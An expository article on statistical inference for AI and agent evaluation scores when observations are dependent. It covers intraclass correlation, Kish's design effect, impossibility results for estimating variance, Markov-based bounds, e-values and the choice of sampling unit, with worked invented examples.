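# Analysing evaluation data when the dependence between observations is unknown

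## What an evaluation score estimates, and how dependence changes its precision

In an AI evaluation, a model, or an agent that acts through software tools, attempts many tasks, and a grader scores each attempt, often just as a success or a failure. Evaluators usually report the average, such as a 70% success rate, and careful evaluators add a margin of error. That margin depends on the number of scored attempts and on whether the scores are dependent, meaning that they rise and fall together. Attempts may share a task template, a simulated user, a website or a grader, any of which can raise or lower many scores at once. Analysts who overlook dependence usually report margins that are too small, by a factor of three on one well-known benchmark. When the strength of the dependence is unknown, the analyst has to make an assumption about it, and that assumption determines the width of the margin.

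### The average and its margin of error

An observation is one scored outcome, such as one run of an agent or one answer to a question. The average of the observations is mostly useful as evidence about a larger population. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a very large, unseen population of questions. The average score on the questions asked estimates the population mean, which is the mean score over that whole population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, calls the population a "question universe". Some evaluators only want to know a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark. *New Report*, which presented the US standards institute NIST's guide to evaluation statistics in February 2026, distinguishes that accuracy from accuracy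 on the wider population of similar questions, and the two need different intervals.

A second evaluation with freshly drawn questions would give a slightly different average. The standard error is the standard deviation of the average over such imagined repetitions, and its square is the variance of the average. Suppose the observations are independent, so that the outcome of one does not alter the probabilities for any other, and suppose each has variance σ². Then, for n observations,

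standard error = √(σ² / n)

For scores of 0 and 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. If 70% of 1,000 answers are correct, the variance of one answer is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the standard error is √(0.21 / 1,000) = 0.0145, or about 1.4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, here from 67.2% to 72.8%. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, because the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed.

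The "95%" describes how the method behaves over repeated use. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value, and a 95% method should reach about 0.95. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated coverage for several kinds of interval. Even with fully independent data, when samples were below 50 and the true proportion was high, the textbook interval's coverage often fell below 0.9, and in some cases to 0.6 or lower. That problem hardly matters with a thousand observations and a success rate near 70%, but dependence still matters because it affects the standard error itself.

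### Why positive covariance widens the interval

Covariance measures whether two observations tend to miss their means in the same direction. It is the average product of their deviations: positive if they tend to be high together and low together, and zero if they are independent. The variance of an average contains the covariance of every pair:

Var(average) = (1 / n²) × [ sum of the n variances + sum of the n(n − 1) covariances ]

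Each pair appears twice in the second sum, once in each order. If all the covariances are zero and the variances are equal, the expression simplifies to σ² / n, whose square root is the standard error above.

Averaging reduces error because runs that went unusually well offset runs that went unusually badly, and this cancellation is more complete with more runs. When the covariance between errors is positive, they tend to have the same sign, so they cancel less and the average tends to be further from the population mean. A confidence interval then has to be wider to have its stated coverage. Negative covariance has the opposite effect. *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015), a survey written for economists, explains that under positive covariance an extra observation from the same group no longer adds completely independent information.

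The covariances matter so much because they far outnumber the variances. With 1,000 observations, the formula has 1,000 variances and 999,000 covariances. A correlation of 0.001 between every pair, too weak to notice in a plot, nearly doubles the variance of the average.

A common shock produces this pattern. It is a cause that moves many or all observations together, such as a grader fault that marks good work as failed throughout a campaign (one complete execution of an evaluation with one model version, harness and grader). If a shock gives every pair the same covariance c, the variance of the average is

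σ² / n + c × (1 − 1/n)

Here σ² is the total variance of one observation, including the part due to the shock. As n grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches c. If grader faults shift the success rate by a standard deviation of 3 points from one campaign to the next, the standard error never falls much below 3 points, however many runs the campaign contains.

### Groups, the intraclass correlation and the design effect

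Most analysts deal with covariance by sorting observations into groups, also called clusters. They allow observations in the same group to depend on one another but assume that observations in different groups are independent, which sets all covariances between groups to zero in the formula.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how alike the members of a group are:

ρ = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

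ρ is also the correlation between two observations in the same group. Each score is the sum of the population mean, a deviation for the group, and a deviation for the individual observation. Two observations in the same group share only the group's deviation, so their covariance equals the variance between groups. Dividing this covariance by the total variance gives ρ.

The average score does not determine this split. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. Results on word problems about small tables varied less between attempts at the same question, and more between questions, than results on problems about logical validity. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) takes a safety example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Only four of 328 held-out prompts drew a response that counted as more harmful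 than a fixed refusal, yet on one of those four the model failed in about half of its sampled responses. If the responses were independent, failures that rare overall would almost never be concentrated on one prompt.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish turned ρ into a correction in 1965. Let every group contain m observations. Each observation then has m − 1 partners in its group, and its covariance with each is ρσ². The n observations contribute n variances of σ² and n(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so that

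Var(average) = (σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The bracket is the design effect, the variance of the average divided by what it would be if all observations were independent. Dependence multiplies the standard error and the width of the interval by the square root of the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the average the same variance.

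Suppose the 1,000 answers above came from 20 groups of 50. At ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the answers give the same precision as about 169 independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, they give the same precision as about 39. The last column of the table shows, by the normal approximation, how often the interval of plus or minus 2.8 points would contain the true value. That interval is correct only if the answers are independent.

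| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Correct 95% margin, in points | Actual coverage of ± 2.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.8 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 671 | 3.5 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 169 | 6.9 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 39 | 14.3 | 30% |

Every row has the same scores and success rate, and only the assumed correlation changes. The scores alone are not enough to determine which row is right.

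Even a weak correlation within groups can greatly increase the standard error when the groups are large. With ρ at 0.01, *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives standard errors that are 1.04 times the value for independent observations with groups of 10, 1.41 times with groups of 100 and 3.31 times with groups of 1,000. Cameron and Miller retell a case from labour economics with 18,946 workers in 49 US states. The correlation within states was only 0.032, but because there were 387 workers per state on average, the correct standard error for a state-level variable was 3.7 times the default one.

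Adding observations to the same groups improves precision only up to a limit. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of groups divided by ρ. Twenty groups can never be equivalent to more than 200 independent observations at ρ = 0.1, or more than 40 at ρ = 0.5, so the 1,000 answers in the table already provide most of the information available from their groups. If all members of a group are identical, the limit is the number of groups. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* concludes that measuring more than one subject per group then brings no advantage.

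Correlations of this size occur in AI evaluations. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, each of 120 prompts received 20 answers. The correlation within prompts was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much precision as 407 independent ones. Miller calculated standard errors for results from Anthropic's models with and without allowing for groups of related questions. Allowing for groups multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, where several questions concern one passage of text, by 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats each question in many languages, and by only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Related questions are therefore a reason to check for dependence, but their presence is a poor guide to how strong it is.

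Repeated agent runs can be even more alike. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and found intraclass correlations between 0.304 and 0.774. The highest was for GPT-5 with web search on the 53 easiest questions. Those 3,392 runs have a design effect of about 50, so they give about as much precision as 68 independent runs. The paper treats a high correlation as desirable because it means the agent behaves consistently, which may be useful when choosing an agent. But it also means that the repeats added very little to the precision of an estimated success rate over new questions. One of the paper's formulas divides by the total number of runs as if all were independent, which here would make the standard error about seven times too small. A later formula divides the variance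 between questions by the number of questions alone, which is correct for this purpose.

### When the formula holds

*A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) derives Kish's correction from a model in which every observation has the same variance, any two observations in a group have the same correlation ρ, and observations in different groups are uncorrelated. With equal weights and groups of equal size m, the design effect is then exactly 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

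Real groups are seldom the same size. Anglin, following Kish, treats the average group size as a reasonable substitute for m, which is fair if sizes vary little. Cameron and Miller give a version that replaces m − 1 with the average size minus one, plus the variance of the sizes divided by the average size. Suppose ten of the 20 groups had 10 answers each and the other ten had 90 each. The average is still 50, but at ρ = 0.1 the design effect rises from 5.9 to 9.1, and the effective sample size drops from 169 to 110.

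A single ρ also cannot represent a second level of grouping, such as runs within scenarios within environments, or correlation that fades with time, as it may when an agent's runs are spread over weeks. The most important condition is independence between groups. A grader fault that affects all 20 groups adds covariance between them, which the formula omits.

Even where the conditions hold, the effective sample size depends on what is being calculated. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports that, in one experiment, the same 1,000 rows of document data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for a threshold at the median and about 621 for one at the 95th percentile. When models are compared, correcting for dependence can increase the estimated precision instead of reducing it. If two models answer the same questions, the variance of the difference between their average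 scores is the sum of the variances of the two averages minus twice their covariance, so positive covariance makes the difference more precise. Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of frontier models. With equal variances, that cuts the variance of the difference by 30% to 70%.

Data with a given effective sample size can also differ from that number of independent trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that using the effective sample size in a binomial probability formula gives only an approximation, because the design effect matches the variance but doesn't specify the rest of the distribution.

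### A data set with two levels of grouping

In an invented example, an agent completes 1,200 runs in 12 environments, where an environment is a software world, application or site. Each environment contains 5 scenarios, which are task set-ups that can each produce several runs, and the agent attempts each scenario 20 times. The scenarios are nested in the environments, meaning that each scenario belongs to exactly one environment. The agent succeeds in 840 runs, or 70%.

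The total variance of a single run is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. In this example its composition is known:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Between environments | 0.021 | 10% |
| Between scenarios within an environment | 0.042 | 20% |
| Between runs of the same scenario | 0.147 | 70% |

The first line is the variation in the agent's success rate between environments, which has a standard deviation of about 14 points. Success rates vary more between scenarios in the same environment, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. The last line is the chance variation that remains when the agent repeats one scenario. Two runs of the same scenario share both the environment and the scenario, so their correlation is (0.021 + 0.042) / 0.21 = 0.3. For two runs of different scenarios in the same environment, it is 0.021 / 0.21 = 0.1.

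Analysts have to estimate such a split from real agent scores. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks to separate the contributions of models, tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools). Its estimates are on the log-odds scale, which suits success rates near 0 or 1, whereas the variances in the table are on the success-rate scale. The split matters for planning because it shows how much adding tasks could help. With so few scaffolds in the data, even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097, on a scale from 0 to 1.

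An analyst who ignores the grouping and treats all 1,200 runs as independent gets a standard error of √(0.21 / 1,200) = 0.0132 and a 95% interval of 70% plus or minus 2.6 points. Later steps in the analysis will change this interval.

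## Why the scores alone cannot reveal the effective sample size

Analysts can estimate how much of the variance each cause contributes, as in the invented data set of 1,200 runs, only for causes that affect some scores more than others. If a cause shifts every score in a campaign by the same amount, its size cannot be estimated from differences between the scores, yet it may be the largest source of error in the average. Better statistical methods cannot solve this, because the scores do not contain the necessary information.

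### A hidden setting that leaves no trace

Suppose the software that runs an evaluation has a setting that nobody records, such as a time limit. At the start of each campaign, a server picks one of two equally likely values and keeps it throughout. The agent succeeds on each attempt with probability 0.6 under one value and 0.8 under the other. Given the setting, the campaign's 1,000 attempts are independent. The mean success rate over all campaigns is 0.7.

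An analyst who runs one campaign will see roughly 600 successes or roughly 800. The usual 95% interval is 60% plus or minus 3.0 points in the first case and 80% plus or minus 2.5 points in the second. The interval contains 70% only if the lower setting produces at least 671 successes or the higher one produces at most 727. That occurs in about one campaign in a million, so the actual coverage of this nominally 95% interval is almost zero.

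The correlation that causes this failure is small. The success rate varies between campaigns with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its variance is 0.01, and the total variance of a score is 0.21. Any two scores in a campaign therefore have a correlation of 0.01 / 0.21 = 0.048. Kish's formula, applied to the whole campaign as one group, gives the 1,000 scores an effective sample size of 21, so the standard error of their average is 10.1 points instead of 1.4.

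Comparing the first half of the campaign with the second, or checking whether successes come in streaks, will not reveal the dependence, because the scores are independent given the setting. More elaborate tests fail too. Under the lower setting, the scores are independent and all have success probability 0.6. Any test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time when scores are independent and have the same distribution will therefore raise an alarm at most 5% of the time under this setting. The same holds under the higher setting, and so for the average over the two. The test detects the dependence no more often than an alarm raised at random 5% of the time would. *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (Vovk, 2025) gives the general form of this argument, which applies to any mixture of independent and identically distributed sequences.

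Running the tasks in random order doesn't help. Shuffling makes the scores exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally probable, but Vovk notes that an exchangeable sequence may still be far from independent. A theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937 shows that an exchangeable sequence of successes and failures that could continue indefinitely behaves as if someone had first drawn a success probability at random and then generated independent scores with that probability. The hidden setting is a simple case of this.

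Sequences of a fixed length can be exceptions. Drawing all 1,000 cards from a shuffled deck of 500 red and 500 black always gives exactly 500 reds, whereas 1,000 independent draws do so at most 2.5% of the time, so a test can tell the two apart. But the draws from the deck are slightly negatively correlated, since each red card makes another red slightly less likely. A test cannot detect the positive correlation produced by a shared setting in this way.

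The interval contains the success probability for the setting that was in force, 0.6 or 0.8, about 95% of the time. That is enough for a claim about that setting, but a claim about how the agent performs in general needs the wider interval.

Here the effective sample size of 21 gives the right variance but the wrong distribution. With 21 independent attempts, averages near 70% would be the most common, but under the hidden setting they almost never occur. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) describes a similar problem with the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, which matters in a search for security flaws. It compares two models that both have a mean success rate of 0.1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.1. In the first, the success rate varies smoothly between cases and is never exactly zero, so the chance of at least one success approaches 100% as attempts accumulate.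 In the second, success is impossible in 47% of cases and has probability 0.19 in the rest, so the chance never exceeds 53%. Replacing the number of attempts with the effective sample size gives a limit of 65%, which is wrong for both models.

### Why a shared shock cancels

The same thing happens with scores on a continuous scale. Let each of n scores be

X_i = μ + S + e_i

where μ is the population mean, S is a normally distributed shock common to all n scores, with variance ρσ², and the e_i are independent normal errors with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Each score then has total variance σ², and any two scores have correlation ρ. The difference between two scores is

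X_i − X_j = e_i − e_j

A shock S shared by every score cancels when the analyst subtracts one score from another, or the average from a score, because both terms contain the same S. The sample variance, the correlation between successive scores and the gap between the two halves of a campaign depend only on such differences, so they are the same whether the shock was zero or 30 points.

The shock S appears only in the average, which equals μ + S plus the average error. An average of 75 fits a population mean of 75 with no shock and a population mean of 70 with a shock of 5 equally well. If the errors are normal, the deviations from the average are statistically independent of the average, so they give no indirect information about S.

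O'Neill (2021), in *The Double-Constant Matrix, Centering Matrix and Equicorrelation Matrix*, uses matrix algebra to show that the standard deviation σ and the correlation ρ affect the deviations only through the product σ√(1 − ρ). (The paper gives this incorrectly as σ(1 − ρ).) If the observed scores in a campaign have a standard deviation of 10, σ may be 10 with no correlation, or 14.1 with a correlation of 0.5.

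Standard estimation methods do not reveal this problem. An analyst might estimate every covariance by multiplying the deviations of each pair of scores, then add up the results to estimate the variance of the average. The sum equals the square of the sum of all deviations, and deviations from an average always add up to zero, so the estimated variance is zero for every data set. If the analyst uses maximum likelihood and rules out negative correlations, the estimate of ρ is also always zero, because μ can match the observed average and the fit then improves as the assumed variance of that average gets smaller. An estimate of "no campaign effect" from a single campaign is therefore uninformative, since any other scores would have produced it too.

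Scores of 0 and 1 contain even less information than normally distributed scores. If their order is random, the only information in 1,000 such scores is the number of successes. Their sample variance is p(1 − p), where p is the observed success rate, so it adds no information beyond that number.

The table shows how large such a shock has to be to matter. The calculations assume 1,000 scores with a mean success rate of 70%, with the whole campaign as one group. The second column expresses each correlation as a shift in the success rate from one campaign to the next.

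| Correlation of any two scores | Standard deviation of the shift, in points | Effective size of 1,000 scores | Effective size of unlimited scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 909 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.4 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.048 | 10 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 14.5 | 10 | 10 |

The correlation of 0.001 that halves the effective sample size corresponds to a shift of only 1.4 points between campaigns. A slightly different server load or a minor update to a grading model could plausibly cause such a shift.

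The last column is 1/ρ, and extra scores become very inefficient well before that limit. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which deals with people's preferences between the answers of language models, solves the variance formula for the number of judgments needed to reach an effective sample size n₀:

n = n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

When ρ = 0.001, the effective sample size stays below 1,000 however many scores are collected. Reaching 500 takes 999 scores, and reaching 900 takes 8,991.

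### When the variance of the average can be estimated

The cancellation argument covers one simple model, and an analyst might hope that a cleverer method would work in a more realistic one. Kojevnikov and Song (2023), in *Some impossibility results for inference with cluster dependence with large clusters*, prove limits that apply to every method. They work with the long-run variance, which is the number of observations times the variance of their average, with all covariances included:

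long-run variance = n × Var(average)

The long-run variance equals σ² for independent observations and σ² times the design effect otherwise. An analyst who knows σ² and the long-run variance can therefore calculate the effective sample size.

In their setting, the analyst knows which group each observation belongs to, and observations in different groups are independent. Observations within a group can depend on each other in any way. If the analyst knows nothing about the dependence, all the observations must be treated as one group.

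The proofs use a shock that becomes weaker as its group grows. In a group of m observations,

X_i = μ + √(1 − δ/m) × ε_i + √(δ/m) × η

Here each observation has its own ε_i, and the whole group shares η. All of these are independent normal variables with variance σ², and δ is between 0 and 1. Two observations in the group have correlation δ/m, which gives the 0.001 in the table for a single group of 1,000 with δ = 1. As m increases, the shared shock η has less effect on each observation, but each observation is correlated with more others, so the covariances still add up to a fixed amount. With one group, the long-run variance approaches σ²(1 + δ). At δ = 1, this is twice the value for independent observations, and the effective sample size stays at about half of n however large n becomes.

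This is a very mild form of dependence, and it is enough for their Theorem 4.1. A quantity is consistently estimable if some estimator gets arbitrarily close to the true value, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, under every distribution the analyst considers possible. If those distributions include the ones with the shrinking shock, the long-run variance is consistently estimable if and only if

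sum over groups of (group size / n)² → 0

With a single group, the sum is always 1. In the invented data set, it is 1/60 (0.017) if the groups are the 60 scenarios and 1/12 (0.083) if they are the 12 environments. More runs in the same 12 environments leave it at 0.083, and only new environments reduce it. One large group is enough to break the condition. If one group always contains a fifth of all observations, the sum never falls below 0.04, however finely the rest are divided. The theorem concerns a limit, so it doesn't provide a threshold below which the sum is small enough for a particular study.

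The proof compares independent observations with observations that share the shrinking shock. Kojevnikov and Song show that the two cases are contiguous in Le Cam's sense, which means that any event whose probability tends to zero in one case also has a probability that tends to zero in the other. If an estimator of the long-run variance worked, the probability of an estimate far from σ² would tend to zero with independent observations. By contiguity, that probability would also tend to zero with the shock present. But the correct value is then σ²(1 + δ), so the estimator would fail.

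Suppose δ = 1 and the analyst knows the population mean, which no one does in practice. The only useful evidence for telling the two cases apart is then how far the average lies from that mean. The variance of the average is twice as large in one case as in the other, so if the cases are equally likely, the best possible guess is right about 58% of the time. More observations do not improve this. If the mean is unknown, no guess does better than a coin toss.

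A similar construction works for crossed groups, as when every grader scores every task. *Bootstrap Inference under General Two-way Clustering* (2026) adds a rare error of size m, which affects an average of one observation per data set. About 37% of data sets contain no such error, and these look the same whatever m is. Yet m changes the distribution of the estimated regression coefficient even in very large samples, so no procedure can estimate that distribution reliably in every case.

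Analysts sometimes describe dependence with a network instead of groups. In a dependency graph, a line joins any two observations that may be related, and sets of observations with no line between them are independent. The graph does not show how strong a relation is. Kojevnikov and Song show that the long-run variance cannot be estimated consistently if a fixed share of all observations are all joined to one another. It can be if the square of the largest number of lines at any observation, times the average number, becomes negligible compared with the number of observations, n. With 1,000 runs, that product is only 27 if every run may depend on three others, but it reaches 1,000 if every run may depend on ten.

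Many graphs meet neither condition, and the number of lines alone does not determine whether the long-run variance can be estimated. In a star-shaped graph, one observation is joined to all the others, which are not joined to one another. The central observation has as many lines as possible, but with normal data of bounded variance the long-run variance can still be estimated, because the remaining observations are independent. A grader fault does not produce a star, because it makes every score depend on every other score, so its graph contains all possible lines.

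### Testing the mean when the variance has no ceiling

An analyst who cannot estimate the variance may still be able to test the mean. Kojevnikov and Song show that a t-test on group averages works without any knowledge of the dependence inside each group, provided there are two or more large groups whose averages are roughly normal. Their Theorem 3.1 rules out even a test when there is only one group.

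The theorem is about testing whether a mean is zero or positive. In large samples, a successful test must keep its false positive rate at or below a chosen level α for every distribution with mean zero. It must also detect a positive mean with probability approaching 1, provided the mean stays above some fixed multiple of the square root of the long-run variance. The ordinary t-test meets both requirements when observations are independent, but no test meets both for any α below one half when the observations form a single group with an unknown dependence structure.

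If the shared shock can have any size, the deviations are useless for estimating the standard error of the average. The analyst then has only the average, a single draw from a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation. An average of 10 could come from a mean of 10 with a small standard error, or from a mean of zero with a standard error of 10. A test that must be valid for every possible standard error can use only the sign of the average. If the true mean is zero, the average is positive half the time, so a 5% test can reject a zero mean in a random 10% of the cases with a positive average. The guaranteed probability of detecting a positive mean is therefore at most 10%, even if that mean is a thousand standard errors from zero.

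This argument requires that the long-run variance has no upper bound, and Kojevnikov and Song state that they assume none because analysts do not know one in practice. An upper bound would make the problem easy. For example, if an analyst can justify assuming that the long-run variance is at most four times σ², an interval twice the usual width is safe in large samples.

As printed, Theorem 3.1 requires only that the shrinking-shock distributions be among the possibilities, which seems too weak for its conclusion. In that family, the long-run variance is at most 2σ², and an analyst can estimate σ² accurately from the deviations when n is large, so a test with its threshold raised by a factor of √2 would work. The conclusion holds if stronger shocks are also possible, as they are for an analyst who knows nothing about the dependence. Theorem 4.1 does not have this problem, because doubling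 the long-run variance is enough to make an estimator fail.

Restrictions on individual scores do not put an upper limit on the long-run variance. Kojevnikov and Song point out that limiting the influence of extreme values, which is enough to make the mean testable when data are independent, does not help when the dependence is unknown. For example, scores of 0 and 1 can never be extreme, but if all n scores are copies of one outcome, their long-run variance is n times σ².

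An analyst who makes a claim only about the present campaign can treat a known common shock as given and use the long-run variance conditional on it, but the same impossibility results apply to any unknown dependence that remains.

### A bound that holds under any dependence

For scores between 0 and 1, dividing the average score by 20 is a correction that is valid whatever the dependence. The mean μ is at least as large as the result in at least 95% of repetitions. This follows from Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative has a probability of at most 1/k of reaching k times its mean. The average score has mean μ under any dependence, because covariances affect the variance of an average but not its expected value. It therefore reaches 20μ at most 5% of the time.

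An observed success rate of 70% gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 0.05 × 70% = 3.5% on the true success rate. Likewise, the observed failure rate of 30% gives a lower bound of 1.5% on the true failure rate, so a separate one-sided 95% upper bound on the true success rate is 98.5%. A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% between its two ends and runs from 1.75% to 99.25%. The bounds don't depend on the number of scores, so a million scores with a 70% success rate give the same bounds as ten.

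No valid bound based on the average alone can be tighter. Suppose a method gave a lower bound of 5%, instead of 3.5%, whenever the average was 70%. Suppose also that a fault makes every run fail in 94% of campaigns, and that the agent succeeds in exactly 70% of its runs in the other 6%. The population mean is then 0.06 × 70% = 4.2%. In 6% of campaigns the method would falsely report a mean of at least 5%, so its error rate would exceed the permitted 5%. The effective sample size of a campaign in this example is about 1.5, however many runs it contains, compared with exactly 1 if every score in a campaign were a copy of a single outcome.

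Research on e-values also shows how much depends on independence. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. To test whether an agent's success rate is 50%, an analyst could assign an e-value of 1.4 to each success and 0.6 to each failure, which average 1 if the hypothesis is true. If the scores are independent, the analyst may multiply these e-values. With 700 successes and 300 failures, the product is about 5 × 10³⁵, which is overwhelming evidence against the hypothesis.

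If the dependence is unknown, e-values can still be averaged, but multiplying them is not valid in general. The average of the same 1,000 e-values is 1.16, which is almost no evidence. *E-values* (2019) proves that whenever a valid method that treats all e-values alike gives a result above 1, the plain average is at least as high. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) also covers methods that treat e-values unequally. Without assumptions about dependence, every valid combination is at most a weighted average of the e-values and the constant 1. An average can't exceed its largest component, so evidence doesn't accumulate as it does under independence.

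### Assumptions that make a useful interval possible

Some assumptions weaker than full independence still give intervals of a useful width. The most common is that some groups are independent of one another. Suppose the 1,000 scores came from 20 campaigns of 50 attempts, each with its own independent draw of the hidden setting. The setting would then no longer cancel from comparisons between campaigns. Their averages would have a standard deviation of 11.8 points, against the 6.5 points expected if all scores were independent, and the analyst could see the excess. The standard error of the overall average would be 2.6 points instead of 10.1. But the analyst cannot fully verify from the scores that the groups are independent. A shock that reached all 20 campaigns would cancel from the differences between their averages, just as a shock that reaches a whole campaign cancels from the differences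 between its scores.

A ceiling on the long-run variance is a weaker assumption in one respect, because the analyst does not have to identify any groups. Resampling methods by Song and by Leung rely on such a ceiling and need no knowledge of the dependence structure. If the design effect is at most 4, the 95% interval for 1,000 scores with a 70% success rate is no wider than plus or minus 5.7 percentage points. The analyst has to choose the limit of 4 from knowledge of the evaluation, such as how far a grader could plausibly shift the success rate from one campaign to the next.

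Analysts of data collected over time often assume weak dependence, meaning that correlation fades as observations get further apart. Each score's covariances with all the others must add up to a limited amount, however many scores there are. Small correlations don't guarantee this, as the example with 0.001 shows. To estimate that amount, analysts also need to know something about which scores are close together, such as the order of the runs. The hidden setting violates the assumption because the first and last runs of a campaign are as strongly correlated as two successive ones, but analysts can't detect this from the scores.

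Data from outside the campaign can supply the missing information. Suppose the success rates of earlier campaigns of the same evaluation had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, far more than their numbers of runs could explain. The analyst can then include that variation in the interval for a new campaign. This assumes that whatever changed between the earlier campaigns is still changing in the same way and by a similar amount. A new grader, model version or server could make that assumption false.

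## Choosing the sampling unit from the claim to be made

An analyst might treat scenarios, environments or whole campaigns as the independent groups. The choice depends on the claim, because the claim determines what would change if someone repeated the evaluation. A claim about new environments has to allow for the possibility that a different 12 would have given different results, which is unnecessary if the claim covers only the 12 tested.

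The sampling unit is whatever the analyst treats as independently drawn from a wider population, such as a run, scenario, environment or user. A factor is fixed if the claim covers only the levels tested, and random if those levels stand for a wider population.

### Three claims about the same 1,200 runs

The invented data set has 12 environments, 60 scenarios and 1,200 runs, and its variance components are known. If a repetition would use new environments, new scenarios and new runs, then

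Var(average) = 0.021 / 12 + 0.042 / 60 + 0.147 / 1,200

Each term is a variance component divided by the number of environments, scenarios or runs in the data. If a factor is fixed under the claim, its term drops out, because every repetition would use the same levels.

| The claim concerns | What a repetition would draw afresh | Standard error, in points | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
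| These 60 scenarios, run again | Runs | 1.1 | 70% ± 2.2 | 1,714 |
| New scenarios in these 12 environments | Scenarios and runs | 2.9 | 70% ± 5.6 | 255 |
| New environments | Environments, scenarios and runs | 5.1 | 70% ± 9.9 | 82 |

A developer who wants to know whether an update broke anything will run the same 60 scenarios again, so only the chance variation between runs matters. A company that uses the agent only in these 12 applications will give it new tasks there, so it needs the middle row. A buyer who will use the agent on different software needs the last row. If the buyer relied on the margin of 2.2 points, the interval would contain the true success rate for new environments only about 33% of the time.

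The effective sample size of 1,714 exceeds the 1,200 runs because every repetition has exactly 20 runs of each of the same 60 scenarios. The comparison is with independent observations, each from a scenario picked at random and so with the full variance of 0.21. A sample like that could contain too many easy scenarios by chance, which adds to its error. Here the mix of scenarios is fixed, so differences between them, including those due to their environments, add nothing to the error. These differences make up 30% of the total variance, which leaves 70%, and 1,200 / 0.7 = 1,714. Survey statisticians get the same gain from stratified sampling, for instance when they interview a set number of people in every region.

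The claim also affects how evaluators should allocate their runs. Doubling the runs of each scenario to 40 would reduce the margin for new environments only from 9.9 to 9.8 points. Spreading the original 1,200 runs over 24 environments, with five scenarios in each and ten runs per scenario, would reduce it to 7.2. The same change would leave the margin for the tested scenarios at 2.2.

A claim about new users needs one more variance term. Suppose simulated users give the agent its instructions, and the success rate varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 points, or a variance of 0.01. Suppose also that each user's effect is the same in every scenario. If ten users each take an equal part in every scenario, they add 0.01 / 10 to the variance of the average, and the margin for new environments and new users is 11.7 points. If one user gives all the instructions, that user adds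 the full 0.01 and the margin is 22 points. The analyst also cannot estimate the 0.01 in that case, because the user's effect is common to every score.

### The fixed-item fallacy

Herbert H. Clark's 1973 paper *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* criticised researchers who tested people on a sample of words and then drew conclusions about words in general. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), which applies the criticism to claims about GPT-4, retells a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. One experimenter believes that people do a task better with nouns than with verbs, and another believes the opposite. Each picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests people on them and finds a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. They cannot both be right about nouns and verbs in general. Each has shown only that one particular set of words was easier than another, and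 testing more people on the same words would make that finding more certain but would not extend it to other words.

Evaluators of agents can make the same mistake. Suppose two teams test the same agent in the 12 environments, each with its own random set of 60 scenarios, and both allow only for variation between runs. They will find a "significant" difference between their results about 45% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. If each team also picks its own environments, this rises to 67%.

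Clark's remedy was a test statistic, min F′, that treats both the people and the words as random. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson compared it in simulations with tests that treat only one of them as random. In extreme cases, these simpler tests gave at least ten times as many false positives as intended. But min F′ was very conservative when the words differed little from one another, which makes real effects harder to detect in cases where the extra protection isn't needed.

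Later critics objected that experimenters seldom pick words at random, and instead match the words in each condition for length or frequency, or rotate them so that every word appears in every condition. Schuurman (2011), summarising papers by Raaijmakers and colleagues, reports that they concluded that careful matching or rotation greatly reduces the bias, and that a test allowing only for differences between people is then enough. AI evaluations can similarly give two models the same tasks, so that a hard task lowers both scores. This removes the difficulty that the models share, but some tasks may still suit one model better than the other. If a model's lead varies from task to task, a claim that it would also lead on new tasks has to allow for that variation.

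The problem also occurs outside language research, in brain imaging. Westfall, Nichols and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found that the statistical models used in brain-imaging research did not properly account for differences between stimuli such as faces or words, so the studies' conclusions technically applied only to the exact stimuli shown.

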